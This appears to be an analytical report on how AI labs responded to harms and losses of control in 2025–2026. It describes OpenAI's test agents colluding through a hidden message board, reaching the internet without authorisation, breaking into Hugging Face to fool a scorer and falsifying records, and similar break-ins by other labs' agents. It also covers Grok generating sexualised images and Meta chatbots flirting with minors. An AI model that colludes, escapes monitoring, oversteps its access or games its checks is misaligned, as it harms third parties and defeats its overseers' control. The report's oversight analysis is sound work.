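xAI was slower to deal with sexualised images. In August 2025 it had launched an image and video tool with a "spicy" mode, and a journalist soon got it to produce topless videos of Taylor Swift. In late December, users on X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and it often did so. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

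On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, which made users easier to identify but left the feature available to anyone who paid. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another on 14 January. Later that day, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January.

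The fix was incomplete. After the announcement, Reuters reporters still got sexualised images from Grok in most of their attempts, even when they said that the people shown had not consented. Four people have also sued xAI over deepfakes (realistic fake images), and KQED reports that the judge let them remain anonymous over xAI's objection. Ahmed Banafa, an engineering professor, told KQED that competitors would take notice if the plaintiffs won.

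### Meta's rules for talking to children

In late April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role play with accounts registered to minors, and that staff had raised concerns internally. Meta called the newspaper's tests manufactured but added some restrictions.

On 14 August, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed a chatbot "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was authentic, said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. The guidelines show what Meta permitted, but not how many children had such conversations or what harm they suffered. Reuters also described a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man who died after a fall on his way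 to meet a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was a real woman.

US senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the next day. On 29 August, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to talk to teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance, and would limit which AI characters they could use. In October it announced controls that would let parents switch off private chats with those characters. In January 2026, days before a trial in New Mexico over children's safety on its platforms, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready.

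Meta eventually did much more than delete a few sentences. But it made each of these changes after a press report, and it kept the guidelines in place for more than three months after the Journal's warning.

### Were the slow repairs harder, or less welcome?

| Fault | Main repair | Time taken | Outside pressure before the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | OpenAI restored the old version from 28 April 2025 | 3 days after the rollout | Users' complaints |
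| ChatGPT's handling of distress | OpenAI updated the default model on 3 October 2025 | 38 days after the Raine suit | Press reports and a lawsuit |
| GPT-4o in the consumer app | OpenAI withdrew it on 13 February 2026 | 171 days after the Raine suit | Many lawsuits |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | xAI deleted posts and changed the prompt from 8 July 2025 | Same day | Public outcry |
| Grok's sexualised images | X announced a ban on undressing real people on 14 January 2026 | About 3 weeks | Two national blocks and official investigations |
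| Meta's guidelines on minors | Meta deleted the passages in August 2025 | Over 3 months after the Journal's report | Questions from Reuters |

The labs corrected the most visible faults within days when doing so was easy. They took longer to correct faults involving features that attract users, such as warm companions, flirtatious characters or tools for making sexual pictures.

Some of the delay occurred because some fixes are hard. A lab can restore an old model in a day, whereas recognising a suicidal user across weeks of conversation requires new tests and clinical advice, and a clumsy safeguard could cut off someone who needs to talk. But Meta could have deleted its guidelines in an afternoon, and X could have switched off image editing in December. OpenAI could also have withdrawn GPT-4o sooner, though the company might reply that doing so suddenly would hurt users who had grown attached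 to the model. These three delays are better evidence about the labs' incentives than the slow work on detecting distress.

OpenAI says it does not try to keep people in ChatGPT for as long as possible, and heise online contrasts OpenAI with social networks, which earn more from advertising the longer people stay. That defence became weaker in February 2026, when OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. The Decoder cites a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 in which OpenAI treated "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to respond slowly, though this does not prove that it knowingly put keeping users' attention ahead of their safety.

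### From harmed users to larger dangers

These cases are only limited evidence of how labs will handle catastrophic risks. OpenAI conceded in its review of the flattering update that its checks on a model's general behaviour were "less robust and formalized" than its checks on risks such as biological weapons, so the failure happened in the weaker part of its process. A lab also loses little by refusing to help with biological weapons, because few customers want that help, whereas many enjoyed GPT-4o's warmth.

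Larger dangers are harder to handle in other ways. OpenAI noticed its mistake in April 2025 because so many people were using the model and complaining about it. A lab gets no public complaints about a model it uses only internally, and it can't count on undoing a catastrophe by restoring an earlier version. A lab that is good at quick reversals may still be bad at acting on faint warnings, such as the one OpenAI got from its testers.

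The closest comparison is probably a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because the harm was rare and severe and OpenAI had advance notice of possible danger. OpenAI's systems flagged the alleged shooter's account for violent content in June 2025. The company closed the account but did not alert the police, and she opened a second account. In February 2026 she killed eight people and then herself, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Survivors allege that OpenAI's safety team judged the threat credible and wanted to tell the police, but that staff responsible for public relations overruled it. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, denies that public relations played any part.

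The survivors' account implies that OpenAI noticed the danger and its leaders were unwilling to act, while Kwon's implies that the company misjudged an uncertain threat. A misjudgment would be easier to excuse, because reporting every violent conversation would expose many innocent people to the police. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the authorities, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly in April 2026, about ten months after the first flag.

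## How did the labs handle the break-ins by their own AI agents in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI failed to stop its own agents, running on its own computers, before they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In the Tumbler Ridge case, by contrast, OpenAI had to judge a stranger's intentions from her conversations.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It tried to seal the test off from the internet, and it switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

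### The warnings before the attack

The trouble began during training, two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent used a shared software service inside OpenAI to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet in ways OpenAI did not allow.

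In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes three occasions on which its staff saw part of this before the attack:

- Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
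- On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents had knocked out the shared service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' access and rebuilt it, and the next day they reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

By the end of 8 July, the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the earlier board or why it mattered. By the company's own account, staff had seen that board at least twice before the break-in, but the news had not reached the people who needed it. That is more damaging than Zvi Mowshowitz's claim that OpenAI detected the board only after the break-in.

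### From the attack to OpenAI's admission

The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, mostly over a weekend. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security data, caught the intrusion within days. The company closed the weakness, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but the company did not yet know whose model they ran on. OpenAI's agents had worked without safety filters, but when Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' filters blocked them because the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff used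 an open model instead.

The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, another alarm went off at OpenAI because agents were attacking its internal systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that the two incidents were probably connected, and told the public on 21 July.

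The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges instead that OpenAI, by its own account, became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The two versions differ less than they seem to, because OpenAI's alarm was about a different attack and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's answer to make the connection.

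OpenAI's first public statement was prompt but incomplete. In it, OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and did not mention the warnings in May, June and early July. A week later, it added that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and "a few accounts" in other tests. It described the earlier episodes in August, first at a security conference and then in its technical report. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that by then the company considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security.

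### What the August investigations found

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It disclosed that it already had an automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and actions and could have caught the attack, but had not run it on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

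That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI had by then studied the incident and knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June staff got an alert, saw the message board and let the run continue.

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters that refuse hacking requests, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do. That reason does not apply to monitoring, because a lab can monitor a model without lowering its test score.

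The test also encouraged cheating. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. These tasks might have had no solution, and OpenAI gave them to a research model it had trained to be highly persistent.

On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigation found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but most joined anyway.

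The investigators also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, given in July, that the agents had broken in to get the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing impossible tasks. They found that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though only in small experiments. The agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, but this should still worry a lab that relies on such records to catch misbehaviour.

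#### How independent was the investigation?

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice, and it gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the investigators say nothing it removed was important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

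The investigators could not question the research model, and there was too much material to read by hand. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that they cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them.

Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) criticised the investigation's terms in a letter to OpenAI, citing a New York Times report that the company had dictated them and allowed data on only one week. The investigators describe a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July, but say they focused mostly on its last week. OpenAI's own response was outside their remit, which is a larger gap. As a result, nearly everything the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The company deserves credit for publishing facts that make it look bad, but nobody independent has confirmed that its account is complete.

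Press reports suggest there were more problems to find. State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, quoting reports that monitoring had been disconnected during earlier tests. People familiar with the company had also said it often ran several tests at once, producing so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models, but on 29 July it found another version still running and shut it down.

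OpenAI then made it compulsory to monitor the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or testing. It began to set clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a run. The 30-minute rule for serious alerts and the two-week training pause also date from this period. OpenAI is also rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and training them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

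The rules on raising concerns may matter most, because the staff who saw the message board in May and June already had a monitor. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also points to warning signs OpenAI missed, and IANS's experts say the postmortem leaves open which standards the industry should adopt. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

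### Incidents that OpenAI did not announce

On 4 September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had been almost inactive for a decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks.

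Fortune (2026) described more incidents that outsiders had discovered. Agents had made nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, leaving links to help each other with tasks. At Vanderbilt University, agents had requested one news page tens of thousands of times and left a user's access key in a public log.

These episodes did far less harm than the attack on Hugging Face, but strangers still had to clean up after OpenAI's tests. The owner of a small website is also much less likely than Hugging Face to work out who is responsible.

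OpenAI began searching about 50 petabytes of data for other cases. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that by 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations, including four Australian government bodies. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that the attack on Hugging Face remained the most severe case OpenAI had found. The company admitted that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied".

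In one of the Australian cases, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after finding out. A company may need some days to check what happened before it alarms a government, but OpenAI had told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and there is no obvious reason to be slower when the target is a health portal.

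### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic reviewed its past test runs and disclosed on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, that its models had also broken into other organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three organisations were breached in tests going back to April, and that malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Anthropic found the first three cases itself, but disclosed the earliest only three to four months after it happened. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in late August, it said it had halted external cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training.

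Meta made a similar disclosure on 5 August. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta, like Anthropic, said it had found that its AI systems had hacked into places they should not have. In September, Google confirmed a breach from May, but only after journalists asked about it. Google may have warned the affected organisation privately before then, but the public waited at least three months.

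| Incident | Who found it | Disclosure lag | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face found the attack; OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | 9 days from the start of the attack to telling Hugging Face, 10 to telling the public | OpenAI shut down the research model, extended monitoring and revised its escalation rules |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Outside researchers made it public on 4 September | Weeks after OpenAI's leaders knew, according to Reuters | OpenAI promised rules on disclosure |
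| OpenAI: Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI, in August | 84 days from access to telling the government | The general changes after Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: three organisations, from April | Anthropic, in a review of past tests | About 91 to 120 days for the earliest case | Anthropic halted external cyber tests and paused riskier training |
| Meta: disclosed 5 August | Meta | Unknown | Unclear |
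| Google: May | Unclear; Google confirmed it after press enquiries | 93 to 152 days to public confirmation | Unclear |

### More than 80 losses of control

The known incidents may be a small part of the total. In its 16 November lawsuit against OpenAI, California alleged that the company had recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. NPR notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

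Little else is public about the 80 cases. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of withholding the full list and of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the cases harmed anyone, or what OpenAI counted as losing control. The 80 cases also can't be compared directly with the 100 organisations OpenAI notified, because one case can affect many organisations or none.

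OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", and that it would continue to work constructively with the attorney general. The first claim is largely true. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. A high count may also partly reflect a thorough search. But OpenAI did not explain in its reply why its staff let the run continue on 27 June or why it took until September to tell the Australian government. If OpenAI wants credit for a thorough search, it could publish the list with the victims' names removed.

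### How the labs measure up

OpenAI did badly at detecting the attack by its own AI. Its staff saw signs of the danger early but did not recognise them, and the victim noticed the attack first. Anthropic and Meta found their own incidents, although Anthropic took months to find its earliest one.

OpenAI disclosed some break-ins much faster than others. It told Hugging Face within hours of linking the break-in to its own systems and told the public a day later, which is as fast as anyone could reasonably ask. However, Hugging Face had already gone public and had found traces of OpenAI in its own investigation, so OpenAI probably couldn't have kept its role secret for long. OpenAI was much slower to disclose the wiki and Medicare break-ins, where no victim had gone public first. Google had the worst record on disclosure, confirming its breach only when journalists asked. Anthropic did better,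 although OpenAI's admission nine days earlier had made such admissions much less damaging for other labs.

OpenAI's early responses were too small for the danger. On 5 July it treated the compromised service as a security fault and fixed it competently, but did not find out why dozens of agents were cooperating against its own systems. After 20 July it responded on a much larger scale, diverting staff and delaying its most important training.

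The lab had two clear chances to stop. It could have ended the run on 27 June, or kept the tests closed after 5 July until someone had explained the agents' behaviour, but it reopened them two days later. It stopped once it knew about Hugging Face, though it took nine days to find every running version of the model.

It is harder to judge so soon whether the fixes will work. OpenAI's changes address the causes it identified, including the failure to pass on warnings. But they had not yet prevented escapes by 20 September, when an agent in a training run again made unauthorised contact with the outside world, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI reacted much faster this time. It stopped the run, paused other work with its most capable models and reported the incident within days.

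### A technical surprise or ordinary negligence?

OpenAI emphasises that the attack was new, calling it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking on its own initiative and saying that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws. One of the outside investigators also expressed surprise on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident "absolutely wild". Four leading labs had break-ins within a few months, which suggests that the whole field had underestimated its agents. California has not shown that a bad culture specific to OpenAI caused the attack.

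The attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The state argues that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. A company can be negligent without foreseeing exactly how an accident will happen. OpenAI was testing whether its models could break into computers, so it had good reason to expect that they might try to break out of the test.

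OpenAI's conduct is also harder to excuse because it could have afforded to do more. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs, which is a lot of money but far from prohibitive for tests of hacking ability. Asking on 27 June why isolated agents had a message board would have taken almost no effort.

That alarm looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. Staff who handle many alerts cannot stop every test that triggers one, and judging the person on call fairly would require knowing how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless. This defends that person better than it defends the company, which decided how many tests to run at once and how many people would watch them.

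OpenAI was surprised in May, when agents first cooperated in ways it had not planned. But by July its staff had seen the message board, the internet access and the takeover of an internal service, so negligence in the everyday sense explains the failure better than surprise does. OpenAI partly accepts this. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary published the same day that they "should have".

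## Do labs hold back a model or stop training when it costs them?

OpenAI stopped a training run in September, something safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had expected labs to find very hard. In a 2024 blog post, Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, asked whether catching an AI trying to escape would convince its developer to slow down or withdraw the AI. He imagined a lab that already relied on its AI for most of its research, and he doubted that the lab would stop.

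He expected people to disagree about the evidence. Models often behave strangely, so staff who wanted to carry on could dismiss the attempt as a glitch, or as an imitation of stories about rebellious machines. The lab would also lose most of its research capacity if it stopped, and its leaders could point to rivals close behind. Other companies would know less about the incident and be even harder to convince.

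OpenAI's conduct before the July break-in at Hugging Face fits the forecast. The tests continued after three early warnings and ended only when OpenAI learned of the attack, so it seems to have responded more to there being a victim than to the warnings. In September, an agent got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. This breach was far smaller than the July attack, but OpenAI still halted much of its work with its most capable models.

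That counts against Shlegeris's pessimism, but his scenario was harder than anything the labs faced in 2026. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell, so it gave up little by shutting the model down. Labs are also moving towards the dependence he described. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post by a software developer, cites Anthropic's own index, in which its model Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research work, up from under 1% in February. If that continues, a lab will lose more each year by withdrawing a model.

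### The main pauses and delays of 2026

| Restraint | Trigger | Length | What the lab held back | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview, April | The model's skill at exploiting software flaws | About 2 months from the announcement, or 4 by Amodei's count | General release | A "significant chunk" of its lead, says Amodei |
| OpenAI halts some reinforcement learning, August | The Hugging Face break-in | 2 weeks, and longer for its largest run | Some training | Later training of new models |
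| Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and some training, summer | Unauthorised actions by its models | Several weeks for the training | Tests and riskier training | Lost time on unreleased models |
| OpenAI's wider pause, September | An agent's contact with an outside chatbot | Over by November for at least some work | Work in which its most capable models used tools | Lost research and training time |
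| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in internal tests | Open-ended | Public release | Sales from an October launch |
| Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Unclear | Unclear | Wider access | Some early sales |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | No incident; a stricter standard | At least 6 weeks | Main training of its next model | Part of any lead over rivals |
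| Anthropic's waiting period, announced 30 November | The risk of runaway self-improvement | 14 days per model | Use of a new model to build better ones | Probably a few days of progress per model |

### Holding back a release

Labs have been holding back models for years. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI said in 2019 that GPT-2, built by a research team Amodei led, was too dangerous to release in full. GPT-2 was very weak by today's standards, which is one reason sceptics don't take such announcements seriously.

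The case for holding back Mythos Preview was much stronger. Anthropic said in April that the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a public release, and limited who could use it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) recounts that a group on the chat service Discord gained access to the model on the first day anyway. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Amodei counts the hold from February to June, apparently starting from when the model was ready rather than when the public heard about it.

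Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Giving up a commercial launch because of a model's behaviour is close to what Shlegeris doubted a lab would do. But OpenAI could still sell its existing flagship, GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up an improved product rather than its main one.

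It is harder to tell whether Google held back a model out of caution. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted access at first, according to Business Today. A company may restrict a new model because it is dangerous, because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone, or because it wants to fix bugs first. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count, so any caution did not slow its releases much.

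Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but the lab can still use it to build a better one. Freedom Bunker cites people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI who said in late November that both labs had unreleased models far more capable than anything on sale, and too dangerous to release. If so, the labs were limiting what customers could use while their own abilities kept growing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations during testing and training, so delaying a launch would not have prevented the break-ins. A lab has to slow training or internal use to reduce the danger of losing control.

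### Stopping training after an incident

OpenAI's two-week halt in August interrupted training, and the company delayed its largest planned run for longer. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic then became the second leading lab to disclose such a pause. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that became public in late July, one involving unauthorised actions by its model Mythos 5.

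Mythos 5 had given Anthropic other reasons for concern. Freedom Bunker reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in late July, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. That is too often for a lab to dismiss them as a fluke, although these were tests and we can infer little from them about ordinary use.

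OpenAI's September pause was broader than its August one. The Associated Press reported it as a pause in training the company's latest models, but OpenAI described it as a pause in training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools, so training without tools may have continued. The company said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

The pause appears to have ended at least in part. By November, OpenAI was using Control Room to supervise research jobs with AI agents, which makes sense only if agents were working again. That does not show when its most capable models returned to training, or whether all of them have. A lab could easily make this clear by announcing the end of a pause as prominently as the start and saying what it had fixed.

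These stops show that labs will interrupt expensive training once something has gone wrong, but they are weaker evidence of whether a lab will do so before anyone is harmed. After the break-in, OpenAI also faced angry attorneys general and reporters, so continuing as normal would have had its own drawbacks. thezvi makes a similar point about Anthropic. He thinks it sometimes does the right thing despite near-term disadvantages, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its choice forced by pressures outsiders can't easily see.

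### Anthropic's six weeks

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is more interesting because, he said, it was not due to any incident or a credible concern about one. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November and moved the start to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at that time. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if progress on safety is unsatisfactory by January.

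Readers of StanislavKrym's post immediately asked whether the pause was real. One reader, Archimedes, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and be moving its computers to the next stage of work on them, which it would have done anyway. Another, Jacob Young, replied that an insider would probably expose such a public pretence. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts.

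In its share prospectus on 26 October, Anthropic said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. Because the company is liable for statements in the prospectus, even Tech Trenches accepts that it postponed something. The delay is probably real, but its length is uncertain because it depends on how firm the original date was.

Anthropic also did not stop all its research. Amodei acknowledges in a note to his essay that smaller experiments continue and will make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). These experiments greatly affect how much the delay slows capability growth, because researchers can use six weeks of them to improve their methods and then start the big run with a better design.

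Even a complete six-week stop would be modest at Anthropic's current pace. ABC News reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, the remaining 46 weeks of a year would still bring as much progress as about 92 weeks did before, so Anthropic is slowing down only relative to its own plans.

Anthropic took other measures alongside the delay, and they may set it back more in the long run. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving Claude's abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others are to follow. Moving staff slows capability work for as long as they stay in their new jobs. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses, begun training sensitive models on isolated computers, and put new frontier releases on hold until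 its software for spotting misuse improves.

### What a 14-day wait does

According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei has also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into making future models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment and exempts safety work. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

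In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) sharply criticizes how little Anthropic is willing to slow down. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would produce an AI that Anthropic could no longer stop. Even if all progress stopped while Anthropic waited at each generation, the six waits would add up to only 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's policy to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks 85 would be fairer than 50.

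In practice the delay is probably shorter than 84 days, because the previous model keeps working during the wait. Suppose that Larch's researchers can run 100 experiments a day with its old model and 120 with its new one. In 14 days they run 1,400 instead of 1,680. The missing 280 experiments would take the new model little more than two days. In general, if a new model makes research *g* times as fast, a wait of *d* days costs

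*d* × (1 − 1/*g*) days

of progress at the new speed. With *g* at 1.2, a 90-day wait costs 15 days. With *g* at 2, the 14-day wait costs a week. The wait therefore bites harder as AI takes over more of the research, but at 14 days it is a weak brake.

The better justification for a two-week hold is that it gives staff time to study a new model before it can influence the next one. If the model has hidden faults, staff may find them before it writes training code, but two weeks is very short for this. OpenAI's staff took about that long to notice their agents' message board in May, and the company did not understand what it had seen until after the July attack. A test designed to find such behaviour might work faster, but the lab would have to know what to test for.

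The exemption for safety work is sensible, since people need to use the new model to study it. But it also gives the lab a lot of discretion. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, and Anthropic decides whether that counts as safety work. Tech Trenches objects that nothing in the announcement requires anyone to check the 14 days or publish a record of which jobs used the model. An outside evaluator could do that with little effort.

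Häggström thinks Anthropic should wait much longer, or stop, whatever its rivals do. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic with an example. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when a careful lab leads but only 60% when another lab does, a careful lab that stops alone may make things worse. With those figures, stopping would still be right if it had a more than 50% chance of causing a worldwide halt that removed the danger. Nobody knows any of these numbers, and a lab is obviously tempted to overestimate how much better it is than its rivals. But someone who reasons this way can sincerely fear catastrophe and still offer only a short delay.

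### What the labs say restraint costs them

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US labs are so close together. If Anthropic were three months ahead, that delay would use up nearly half of its lead. In October, he wrote on X that holding back Mythos had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

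Rivals' behaviour makes this plausible. Google made four releases, and Freedom Bunker reports that Chinese labs published new flagship models nearly every month of 2026. One of those labs, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it scored 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index. A lab that slows down in this market can fall behind, and its restraint does little to slow the field because its rivals keep releasing models.

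Sceptics reply that Anthropic kept selling new products throughout. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first pacing essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its stock-market debut, though it restricted Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products, told CNBC. These releases show that Anthropic had not stopped. They are weaker evidence that the delay cost it nothing, because the models it sold in November had been trained earlier. Starting pretraining later should delay a product release some time in 2027.

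The delay may also have saved Anthropic some money in the short run. The company had to buy extra computing power at short notice in the third quarter, so it probably had other uses for the chips that pretraining would have occupied, such as serving more customer requests with its existing models. But the delay also means its next model will come later, and nobody can yet measure how much that will hurt the company.

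OpenAI has said less about what it gave up by stopping. It has estimated how much monitoring adds to its computing costs, but that measures the expense of working more safely, not of stopping. To judge its sacrifice, outsiders would need to know how many training days it lost in August and September and how much of that work it made up later.

### Why did Anthropic's shares rise?

On the day Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45. This looks like strong evidence that either investors reward care, which makes restraint profitable, or they saw that the delay would cost the company nothing.

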